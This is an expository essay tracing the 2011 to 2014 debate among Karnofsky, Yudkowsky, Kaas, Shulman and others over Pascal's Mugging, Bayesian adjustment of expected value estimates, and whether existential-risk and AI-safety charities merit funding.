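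One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch, a philosopher now known as William MacAskill and a co-founder of Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities. The charity Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes, and a published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. Even if the charity wasted the other 26%, the cost would rise only to about $4.60 ($3.40 ÷ 0.74), which still looked excellent. Crouch concluded that he could recommend the charity without finding out how it spent the rest. Six weeks after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported that errors in the original calculation had made deworming look nearly 100 times cheaper than it was, a mistake far too large for Crouch's 26% allowance for waste to cover.

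Karnofsky had also met many people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. He thought EEV failed in more ordinary cases too. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. EEV implies that you should let the child drown and fund the research.

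He also expected EEV to encourage secrecy. If donors ranked charities by theoretical estimates, a charity that published its results could only reveal that it had fallen short. Beckstead disagreed in a comment on GiveWell's LessWrong copy of the post, arguing that donors who calculated properly would treat a refusal to share information as strong evidence that a charity didn't work.

Karnofsky thought that restaurant reviews showed the problem most clearly. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, although its average is lower. The website BeerAdvocate deals with this by adjusting each beer's score:

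(v ÷ (v + m)) × R + (m ÷ (v + m)) × C

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average rating, C is the average rating for all beers on the site (3.66 at the time), and m is 10. The formula in effect starts every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site average. With the same values of C and m, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

The site gave no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100. Karnofsky believed that it had once used more, and that little-known beers overtook famous ones when it lowered the number. The adjustment is harder to make for charities, because nobody knows the average to start from. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others.

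### Averaging the prior and the estimate

Charities have no equivalent to the number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in an estimate instead. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Amodei's model starts with a prior, a description of the amount of good that actions of this kind usually do, and treats a new estimate as an imperfect measurement of the truth.

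If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. For a prior with mean M and variance V, and an estimate X whose error has standard deviation s:

adjusted value = (M/V + X/s²) ÷ (1/V + 1/s²)

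Karnofsky set the prior mean at 0 and its variance at 1, so that one unit is the typical size of the good or harm that an action does. Multiplying the top and bottom by s² then gives

adjusted value = X ÷ (s² + 1)

For an estimate of 10, the result depends heavily on the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.099 |

A donor can take a precise estimate almost literally and should nearly ignore a very rough one.

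Karnofsky applied this to the mugger. He assumed that the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. Replacing s with X gives

X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5 after adjustment, a claim of 10 is worth 0.099, and a claim of 1,000 is worth 0.001. For a large claim X, the adjusted value is just under 1/X, so raising the stakes makes the mugger's offer less attractive. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

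People who used EEV often thought they were being cautious. They would say that even if their estimate was 99.99% likely to be worthless, the remaining 0.01% was enough to justify acting on it. For a claimed value of one million, this gives an expected value of 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth, so a discount that seems large can be 100 million times too small.

Independent evidence reduces the discount. The average of 100 independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, has an error of 1, which raises the adjusted value from 0.099 to 5. A claim of 1,000 would need a million independent estimates, each with an error of 1,000, for its adjusted value to reach half its stated value.

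Karnofsky used the mathematics to defend rules of thumb, such as demanding more evidence from people who ask for more money and preferring conclusions that several unrelated arguments support. He didn't want donors to use the formula to rate charities. He thought they could rarely put reasonable numbers on the prior or the error, and that his intuition drew on far more information than he could write down. He trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework and said he would probably oppose EEV even if the framework turned out to be flawed.

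Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who had founded Giving What We Can with Crouch, agreed with much of this. Someone who scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score on the next one, for the same reason. But Ord pointed out that maximizing expected value is still right if the expected value is calculated correctly, and that Karnofsky was criticizing the use of unadjusted numbers. Karnofsky confirmed that he did not oppose maximizing expected value.

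Amodei thought the disagreement went deeper. He wrote that expected value might be the right goal, but that calculating it explicitly could be like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He took asteroid impacts and nuclear war seriously as existential risks, but didn't expect to ever face a real choice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity.

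### What the formula assumes

The result for the mugger depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays at 10, the adjusted value is X ÷ 101. A claim of 1,000 is then worth 9.9 and a claim of one million is worth about 9,900, so the mugger can win by naming a larger number. The adjusted value falls as the claim grows only if the error grows faster than the claim's square root, which is a reasonable assumption about a stranger who makes numbers up.

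The formula also needs a prior with thin tails, which treats extreme values as almost impossible. Under Karnofsky's prior, the probability density is lower at 10 than at 0 by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. This can lead to bizarre results even with good evidence. If a careful study found that a project was worth 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100, almost anyone would conclude that it is very valuable. The formula would reduce its value to 0.1, because the prior rules out 1,000 even more firmly than the study rules out 0.

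The mugger's argument is much stronger under a prior with thicker tails. Suppose the probability of an action being worth at least X falls in proportion to 1 ÷ √X. An estimate of X with an error of X barely changes this prior, since a true value of X would produce that estimate only about 1.65 times as often as a true value of 0. The adjusted value then grows roughly with √X, so a claim 100 times larger is worth about ten times as much.

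Karnofsky said that his analysis also applied to the logarithm of an action's value, which allows for much greater differences between charities. But if the prior and the error have the same fixed spread on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted value is roughly proportional to the square root of the claimed value, so a claim of a trillion still ranks above a claim of a million. For the adjustment to remove this advantage, the error, measured in orders of magnitude, must grow with the claim.

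Another commenter on LessWrong blamed the symmetry of the bell curve, under which an uncertain action is almost as likely to do great harm as great good. If Warren Buffett offered you a free hand of poker and a billion dollars if you won, you might doubt that he meant it, but it would be silly to ask him to play for $100 instead. Symmetry explains only part of the formula's result, though. If the prior allowed no negative values, the adjusted value of a very large, rough claim would be about 0.8, higher than before but still small.

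### When the prior and the evidence clash

Yudkowsky objected to a chart in GiveWell's post that combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, to get 5. If the prior and the estimate's standard deviation were both right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion attempts. Yudkowsky said that anyone who got this result should conclude that one of the inputs was wrong, and he called averaging the prior and the estimate a blind use of mathematics.

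He was right about that chart, though a reader suggested that Karnofsky had only meant it to show how the adjustment works. The objection has less force against the mugger, because when the error is as large as the claim, a high estimate isn't surprising even if the true value is close to 0, so it isn't evidence that the model is wrong. Yudkowsky also told supporters of the institute that they should argue for a "medium probability" of a large impact or not argue at all.

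Several readers objected that existential risk doesn't follow a bell curve. A programme to deflect asteroids either saves the world or, far more probably, does nothing, and it has hardly any chance of killing billions. Karnofsky answered that his prior described the expected value of actions, not their outcomes, and that the error was how far someone might misjudge that value. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so the expected value of tracking them needs only a modest adjustment. The chance of a catastrophe from some poorly understood technology is closer to a wild guess, so the expected value of trying to prevent one needs a much larger adjustment.

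This is a good answer to the objection about outcomes, but it doesn't justify the thin tails, because the expected values of different actions could also vary enormously, particularly if one action in a million affects whether humanity survives.

### Kaas's reply

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Steven Kaas made the most detailed case against the adjustment. The Singularity Institute paid for the work.

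He started with an example that supports Karnofsky's basic idea. A charity trying to invent "metawidgets" has a 49.99% chance of achieving nothing, a 50% chance of achieving 1 unit of good and a 1 in 10,000 chance of achieving 100 units, for an expected value of 0.51. A study then reports that the value is 100. Half the time such a study reports the true value, and otherwise it picks one of the three values at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 when the true value is 100 as when it isn't. After the report, the expected value rises only to about 0.54.

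Kaas also warned against counting the same doubts twice. An analyst who thinks that most charities disappoint may already have lowered an estimate for that reason, and a donor who adjusts it again lowers it too much. But Kaas mainly argued that the adjustment can overturn the case for existential risk charities only if the prior is extreme.

He illustrated this with Anna Salamon's 2009 estimate that work on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar. A good aid charity saved a life for about $1,000, so AI work would still save more lives per dollar on average if the estimate had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the work otherwise saved no one. To favour the aid charity, a donor would have to put that chance below about 1 in 10,000, or far lower if future lives count.

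Cutting Salamon's figure by a few orders of magnitude would matter to a donor who counts only people alive today, although Kaas suggested it might not affect the point much. If the figure is 1,000 times too high, AI work saves only eight times as many lives per dollar as aid, and to prefer AI work the donor has to think the corrected estimate is at least 12% likely to be right. A sceptic could easily think it less likely than that without having an extreme prior.

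His asteroid example rests on better evidence. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. Astronomers had spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of this kind. Counting only people now alive, that works out at about $10,000 per life, ten times the price of good aid. But if humanity's future is worth even ten times as much as everyone now alive, the asteroid programme was about as good a use of money as the aid charity.

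Extreme priors also lead to bad predictions about charities already studied. Carl Shulman had pointed out that vaccines in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, fewer than one charity in 30,000 should be more than four standard deviations above the average, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven.

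Shulman drew a stranger conclusion in what he called the "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting for a very long time, then some efforts to protect it, such as asteroid tracking, are immensely cost-effective. Under a thin-tailed prior, almost certainly no charity is that effective, so someone who trusts the prior should conclude that humanity is doomed. But a prior about charities, based on everyday experience, shouldn't determine whether we expect humanity to survive.

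Kaas added a test for anyone who claims to find astronomical waste almost impossible. In it, a magic coin always lands on heads if the waste is real and preventable, and is fair if not. Most people would start to believe in the waste after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads are enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one against, so people who would change their minds at that point can't have started with odds much lower than that.

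### Which priors bring back the mugger

Karnofsky thought the main question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold if it does. Otherwise, the largest imaginable impacts dominate the calculation, which then favors giving in to the mugger. He argued that any model simplifies reality and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications.

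Kaas replied that even a prior that passed this test might leave existential risk as the top priority. He considered a prior under which every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars and the chance of saving at least X falls as X^−1.5. The chance that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. The impact in the second case is 100 times as large and the probability is 1,000 times smaller, so the evidence for such a charity has to be only about ten times as strong.

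He thought that evidence could easily be strong enough to overcome very long odds. If you meet an acquaintance in a foreign country, the odds against it being that person may have been billions to one, but seeing their face soon convinces you. Evidence about charities is weaker than this comparison suggests. You already know the acquaintance's face and can check by saying hello, whereas nobody has ever seen a charity prevent an AI catastrophe and learned from it how to recognize such a charity.

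Kaas also insisted that a prior needs some justification besides the sensible decisions it leads to. Karnofsky based his prior partly on actions whose results he had seen in his own life. Kaas didn't think Karnofsky could learn much from these about projects designed to affect the whole world, just as a million white swans in the northern hemisphere don't prove that the first swan in the southern hemisphere will be white.

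Karnofsky replied that he had claimed only that the adjustment defeats the case for an existential risk charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong evidence of its own effectiveness. He also denied that very low probabilities are unreasonable in themselves. If someone tells him that they will pick a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, he must give at least one of those numbers a probability of 10^−100 or less, yet he will probably believe them if they then report that they picked it.

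His prior also concerned how good an action is compared with other actions, including its indirect effects. Suppose one project has a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, while another has an even chance of saving one person. Counting only the lives saved directly makes the first look vastly better, but leaves out what the person saved by the second might do for the future. Beckstead made the same point under Kaas's post, arguing that if humanity has a decent chance of a very long future, ordinary good deeds may affect that future too, and work aimed directly at existential risk might not be many orders of magnitude better.

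Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect. He supposed that a country of 100 million people brings space settlement forward by one month, so that each person accounts for about a billionth of a year. A year's delay is about as bad as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction. Saving one person for $1,000 is therefore worth a reduction in extinction risk of about one in billions of billions. A $1 million project to prevent extinction would do as well if it had a one in 10^15 chance of succeeding. This estimate covers only the speed of settlement. Saving lives in poor countries might also make the world slightly safer or more dangerous, and that effect could be much larger, but Kaas acknowledged that he couldn't say which way it went.

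### The review of the Singularity Institute

By then, GiveWell had decided not to recommend the institute. Karnofsky explained why in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, after years of requests from GiveWell's readers. Most of the review was about the institute's ideas and competence, and only a short section was about the stakes.

He thought that even an AI designed to be "Friendly" would probably be disastrous. He also thought that the institute had ignored the option of building AI as a "tool" that displays its answers instead of an "agent" that acts on them, and that later technology would probably make the institute's theories irrelevant. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and would increase it if it did.

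He was also worried about the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals against which donors could measure it. Its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational, and it spent much of its time on things other than AI research. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

Under the heading "But if there's even a chance …", Karnofsky answered supporters who granted all this but told him the goal was so important that the institute would be a good investment even with weak arguments, disappointing staff and a tiny probability of success. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts. He added that readers didn't have to accept his reasoning, since Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, also rejected the argument.

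He considered reducing the risk of global catastrophe a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to investigate it further. But he denied that donors should support a weak organisation because it is the only one working on an important problem. He suggested that they put their money into a fund reserved for existential risk and wait for something better, as Jonah Sinick had concluded in 2010. He thought that withholding the money would help the institute's mission more than donating it, partly because the institute would then have a reason to improve.

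Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In his full response that July, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had often managed it badly. The institute had won judgments against the two former employees who stole the money, and now had at least three people checking its accounts. Muehlhauser said it had spent its time attracting supporters because a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem.

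Muehlhauser wrote only a few sentences about Pascal's Mugging. He announced that Kaas would respond to Karnofsky's earlier posts, and said that the institute argued that "the probability of a large impact is not tiny". But he had opened his case for existential risk by quoting Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^16 future lives are at stake. He used this number to show that the problem mattered, while denying that he needed it to make up for a tiny chance of success.

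This is consistent if the institute itself had a reasonable chance of making AI safer. Kaas later argued that it was normal for each dollar to have only a tiny effect on such a large event, and compared the institute's work to political campaigns and medical research. But campaigns have won elections and laboratories have cured diseases, so donors have some idea of what their money can achieve. The institute had no such successes, which is why Karnofsky cared so much about its competence.

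### Pascal's scams

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, best known for his early work on digital currency, made a broader attack in 2012. On his blog he warned against "Pascal's scams", which he defined as movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. In his example, someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, and a simple expected value calculation implies that the attempt is worth almost $1 million of effort.

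Szabo objected that low probabilities outside a lottery usually come from poor information. People with such poor information can't distinguish odds of 1 in 1,000 from odds of 1 in a billion, although a $1 billion prize has an expected value of $1 million at the first odds and $1 at the second. They may also overlook harmful consequences, and they can rarely name an affordable test that would prove them wrong.

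Uncertainty about the odds reduces the expected value less than Szabo's argument might suggest. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 billion seem equally likely to be the true odds, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the gamble is still worth $500,000. A donor who wants to discount it further needs a reason to think that people who make such claims usually exaggerate.

In a remark that Kaas quoted, Karnofsky said that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of these had worked out. Kaas replied that a few failures are weak evidence against a project estimated to have only a 10% chance of success. There is about a one-in-three chance that ten such projects would all fail, even if each estimate was correct. Fifty failures in a row would be much harder to explain, but neither Karnofsky nor Kaas had counted how many projects had been given such estimates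 or how many had failed.

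## Why AI risk advocates rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, 2009–2014

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the Singularity Institute deserved money, but they agreed that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit was a bad reason to donate. Yudkowsky told his supporters to stop using that argument. He wanted them to show that a large effect had a "medium probability". People who worked at the institute gave different answers about whether its work met this standard.

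### Large payoffs and small probabilities

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, described a lunch conversation that March in which he said that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh all our finite mistakes combined. Someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's Wager.

Yudkowsky often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. One person would say that cryonics might add a thousand years to your life, and another would call this Pascal's Wager. He thought the second person was reasoning like this:

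1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. The argument for it would therefore work even if the probability were tiny.
3. The probability is therefore tiny.
4. So why bother thinking about it?

In Yudkowsky's view, Pascal's Wager fails because the Christian God is such a complex hypothesis that its probability is minute, and because equally likely gods would punish the same behaviour. To dismiss cryonics on the same grounds, a critic has to show that it shares these faults, not just that its payoff is large.

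Four years later, one of his readers estimated the chance that cryonics would work. The reader gave at least a 95% chance that preserving the information in a brain preserves the person, 80% that freezing keeps that information, 30% that a future society can recover it, and 20% that the company keeps the body frozen and somebody wants to revive it. The product is about 5%, which was enough for the reader to pay $20 a month but not $200. Another reader pointed out that the estimate left out the chance of dying in a way that leaves the brain intact. By that reader's estimate, more than half of deaths in their own age group were too sudden or destructive, which would cut the 5% to about 2%. These are rough guesses, but most people would not consider a 2% chance of dying in an operation negligible.

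The question at lunch was a better objection to Yudkowsky's argument about an infinite future than to cryonics. He answered in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* that many simple laws of physics would let a civilisation run forever, so an infinite future also had a substantial probability. But an infinite loss outweighs any finite one at any probability above zero. His argument would therefore have been just as strong if the chance had been one in a googol, which is what people dislike about Pascal's wager.

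### "Medium probability"

The 2009 post used cryonics and physics as its examples. Yudkowsky gave a figure for AI in 2011, after the mathematical physicist John Baez interviewed him for a blog. In the discussion that followed, which included an argument with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, he wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He added that if someone could show the odds were under about 1%, he would drop AI until people had dealt with more realistic dangers, such as nanotechnology.

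Someone who simply multiplied probabilities by 10^38 would not need a 1% cut-off. Yudkowsky's reason for the cut-off was that if a risk fell below it, a likelier catastrophe would deserve the money more. This reasoning helps a donor choose between two existential risks, but not between existential risk and malaria.

One reader offered to bet against the 10% figure at 1,000 to 1. The offer was safe for the reader because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after human extinction. Another reader asked for a calculation supporting even the weaker claim that the chance was at least 1%.

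That August, Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post about expected value estimates, "If you can't argue for a medium probability of a large impact ..." He said he had repeatedly told other people at the institute to stop using the small-probability argument, and had told cryonics supporters the same.

One of his two reasons was that the argument shuts down debate. If a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough, nobody needs to ask whether the real chance is one in ten or zero, and a listener may reasonably suspect that the speaker expects to lose that discussion. Karnofsky had similarly complained a year earlier that most arguments for these charities would sound equally good whatever the facts were.

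Yudkowsky also rejected the argument because he didn't think he needed it. He believed that machines smarter than humans would very probably have an extremely large effect, and that people could do something about it. He called any worldwide plan for charity "just stupid" if it spent less than $10 million a year on Friendly AI. That amount was about 18 times the institute's 2009 budget.

His comment didn't make clear whether AI's impact or a small charity's had to be probable. AI might be very likely to transform the world even if the charity was very unlikely to influence how. One reader noted that Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability that the institute would succeed, and said he had also not given one when asked by email and in public.

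### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, thought the institute's chance of success was small. He asked Yudkowsky what people like him should do, since they still had to decide whether supporting the institute was rational, even if it preferred not to discuss the matter.

Yudkowsky suggested that donors who doubted the institute look for an option more likely to work. They might think, for example, that the Future of Humanity Institute or Giving What We Can had a good chance of helping to create an effective organisation later. If no option seemed reasonably likely to work, he argued, they should still find the most competent people working on the problem and "gamble on something interesting happening" rather than do nothing.

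Dai had the same gut feeling, but he wanted a theory to justify it. He gave some credence to the view that utility has no upper limit. Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that people who are unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. Dai reasoned that if Pascal's argument worked, the delegates for unbounded utility should get to spend part of his resources on Pascalian bets. But he wasn't sure that it worked, or that safe AI would be the best such bet. He asked whether there was a better way to choose than going with his gut, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

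Yudkowsky's fallback is also in tension with his own rule. A donor who can't find anything with a medium probability of success, and funds the most competent people anyway, is betting on a small or unknown chance because so much is at stake. That may be sensible, but it needs a defence other than the medium-probability rule.

### Szilard, Fermi and Rabi

Yudkowsky stated the rule most strongly in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He wrote that he had rejected Pascal's Wager for as long as he could remember, because anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. But he thought that people who reject such bets can make a different mistake by underestimating the chance.

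His example comes from the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard worried that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and make nuclear weapons possible. Enrico Fermi responded "Nuts!", so Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi asked what that meant, put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

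Yudkowsky thought Fermi had no physical reason to put the probability of a chain reaction as low as ten per cent, because known physics already suggested that one would work. He suspected that Fermi had made up a number that sounded suitably sceptical, and would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky therefore did not take the exchange as a lesson in multiplying a low probability by a high impact, although Rabi seems to win the argument that way.

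It is easy to get a tiny probability by listing many things that must all go right while leaving out alternative routes to the same result, or by putting Szilard in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them, most of whom are wrong. Someone who then multiplies that probability by enormous stakes may still act, because the second mistake makes up for the first. But if they ignore low probabilities instead, they will do nothing, which Yudkowsky called being half rational. He proposed testing any rule of reasoning by asking whether following it would doom a planet that really was in danger. The test is one-sided because it doesn't count what people would waste on imaginary emergencies.

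Yudkowsky soon raised a problem with the example. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, he reported a plausible argument that every route to the bomb may have depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. If so, nuclear weapons were nearly impossible and Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, though Yudkowsky still couldn't see why it should be 10% instead of 2% or 50%. In that case, the story supports Rabi's original point that a fair estimate of 10% is reason enough to take a deadly danger seriously.

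Yudkowsky never fixed the bounds of "medium", but his remarks from 2013 suggest a rough range. He was usually happy to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1%. He thought 10% was far too high to leave out of a major decision, although he would have been uncomfortable building his life around it. He found Salamon's 7% acceptable and compared it to the odds of an internet start-up succeeding, but said he would have disowned a calculation that gave a probability of 1 in 2,000 at best.

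### Danger, solutions and donations

A medium probability could mean the chance that AI is dangerous, that anybody can make it safe, or that one donor's money changes the outcome. These chances can differ by many orders of magnitude, and people who argued about "the probability" often had different ones in mind.

In May 2011, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who thought highly of the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records that Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky and Amodei mostly questioned whether the work would help. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined, and trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought people who know nothing about bombs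 can't prepare anything useful for the bomb squad. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Tallinn replied that doing nothing would be much worse, but he also said the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing at the time. A donor could therefore accept his estimate of the danger and still doubt that another $1,000 would make any difference.

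In 2013, a LessWrong user asked the institute, by then renamed MIRI, for the basis of its supposed medium probability of finding a solution. In the discussion, *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky answered that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. One more person adds little to a rope that many people are already pulling, he wrote, but "this is not a well-tugged rope!" He saw no reason to expect failure just because the problem was important.

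A user called Furcas objected that progress isn't success. MIRI was in a race with researchers who had an easier task, because they didn't have to make their AI safe, and being 80% of the way to a solution would be worthless if everybody died first. Furcas thought that *if* humanity reached a good future, there was perhaps a 50% chance that MIRI would have helped. But Furcas considered a good future unlikely. If its chance were 2%, say, then the chance that humanity survives and MIRI has helped would be

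0.5 × 0.02 = 1%

Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to estimate his chance of doing something that looked impossible. He pointed to his earlier successes, including a popular Harry Potter story he had used to recruit talented mathematicians. He added that if Furcas didn't accept this reasoning, Furcas could also ignore his advice not to multiply small probabilities.

That is as close as Yudkowsky came to answering Wei Dai, and it lets anyone who thinks success is unlikely ignore the rule. Dai replied that a small chance of success justifies a donation only if the work does no harm. Some of MIRI's research might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and that risk could outweigh a small chance of solving the problem.

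Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought that 10% was much too high for the chance that MIRI would make the difference between survival and extinction. He still considered it worth funding. People also fund malaria vaccine research and political campaigns, though most laboratories working on a vaccine never produce one and most campaigns don't change the result. The world economy produced about $80 trillion a year, so even a one-in-ten chance of preventing extinction would be worth trillions of dollars. Governments and philanthropists had spent money on the threat from asteroids, a much less likely danger. By the standard of that spending, a charity as small as MIRI could be a good investment even if its chance of success was far below 10%.

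Shulman's argument requires some estimate of MIRI's chances, but not a medium probability or 10^38 future lives. He thought one could estimate those chances much as investors judge start-ups, from the founders' record and the usual success rate. Yudkowsky distrusted such methods because he thought they would have ruled out Apple, Google and his own earlier projects. In 2016 Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, said its odds weren't "stellar" but were higher than 1%.

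In a note at the end of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky explained that his rule applied to whole projects, not single donations. Each donated dollar adds only a tiny amount to the probability that a large, all-or-nothing effort succeeds, but he did not consider this Pascalian if the effort as a whole has a serious chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that a $300 million research programme would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. The programme would lower the risk of extinction by three percentage points. Each $1,000 donated to it would, on average, lower the risk by one in ten million. In expectation, that would save 700 of the seven billion people alive in 2013, even without counting future generations.

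If the programme's chance of preventing the catastrophe is only one in 10,000, the same $1,000 would save an expected 0.7 lives, about as many as GiveWell had expected from a good vaccine charity. At lower probabilities, the case for AI research over vaccines depends on counting people who don't exist yet. The donation is the same size in both cases, so the result depends on how likely the whole programme is to work.

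A later post on the EA Forum, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, defends small contributions in a similar way. Looking both ways before crossing a road has a minuscule chance of saving your life on any one occasion, but doing it every day is plainly worthwhile. One person signing a petition or attending a protest is also unlikely to decide anything. A rule that discards every small probability would reject each of these actions, even though most people approve of them taken together. This answers critics who object to small contributions as such, but it doesn't support a project that is unlikely to succeed, because even all the donations to it combined have only a small chance of achieving its goal.

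### Did the advocates change their position?

In 1999, before he founded the institute, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, so he wasn't relying on a remote chance of disaster. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and still wanted to hurry AI along, and he has since called his thinking from that time badly mistaken. His early estimate doesn't fit well with a reading of the medium-probability rule as a retreat. A critic could hold that supporters of AI research first relied on enormous stakes, and that their leaders disowned the argument once GiveWell had attacked it.

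Yudkowsky's post on Pascal's Wager had named a minute probability as one of the Wager's faults more than a year before Larks calculated, in August 2010, that a dollar might save 10^18 lives. That same month, Jonah Sinick's post *Other Existential Risks* responded to people who claimed a high probability that runaway AI would arrive soon. Sinick complained that the institute had never published a numerical comparison between AI and other dangers. The 10% figure and the 1% cut-off also came before GiveWell's post of August 2011.

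Yudkowsky's position became more explicit over time. In 2009 he argued only that a large payoff doesn't make a probability small. By 2013 he was rejecting "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk, and he had explained that this didn't apply to the effect of a single dollar. His claim to have always held this view rests on memory, but the earlier texts are mostly consistent with it.

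It is more believable that the wider group retreated from arguments based on tiny probabilities than that Yudkowsky did. When Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that many LessWrong readers found Pascal's Mugging arguments sufficient, Yudkowsky asked who these people were. Two years earlier, he had complained of having to tell his own colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities. Larks had publicly argued this way, and in 2013 Bostrom published calculations that used reductions in risk as small as 10^−20. Supporters did make the argument Karnofsky was answering, though Yudkowsky did not.

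Because the rule counts only medium probabilities, it also gives advocates who want to keep working on a problem a motive to raise their estimates. Yudkowsky suspected Fermi of a similar bias, choosing a number that would end the conversation. Shulman remembered Yudkowsky saying that he needed to believe in his chances to stay motivated, which Yudkowsky denied. Salamon, whom Shulman named as a witness, recalled remarks that might have suggested a wish to avoid the subject, but no endorsement of false beliefs.

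Yudkowsky's own later estimates made the rule harder to maintain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes his 2022 post "Death with Dignity" as expressing the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon. That put the probability of disaster far above his old threshold, but the chance of averting it seemed to have fallen far below it. One reader asked whether people should work instead on threats they had a better chance of stopping.

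## How funders and advisers limited the weight of expected value, 2013–2021

On 16 January 2014, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss existential risk. GiveWell had begun advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, so Karnofsky now had to say where a lot of money should go. He couldn't decide that just by objecting to other people's calculations. Over the next few years he developed working rules for choosing causes, and AI risk still rose to the top under those rules.

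### The 2014 conversation

For the sake of argument, Karnofsky granted that the far future might hold N lives, and that creating them would be as good as saving them. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), records that he first wrote 3^^^3 on the whiteboard. When Yudkowsky protested, Karnofsky said it was really something like 10^50, which was "almost the same". He was joking, but many people who talked about astronomical stakes did fail to distinguish the two numbers.

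The three then spent much of the first nine pages finding out that they meant different things by "existential risk". Karnofsky took it to mean an event that kills everyone more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used Bostrom's broader definition, which also covers a permanent loss of potential. Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, meaning threats of unprecedented damage to the whole world, and thought the distinction hardly mattered. He thought any enormous shock might permanently end rapid progress, since it began only with the Industrial Revolution and nobody fully understands what sustains it.

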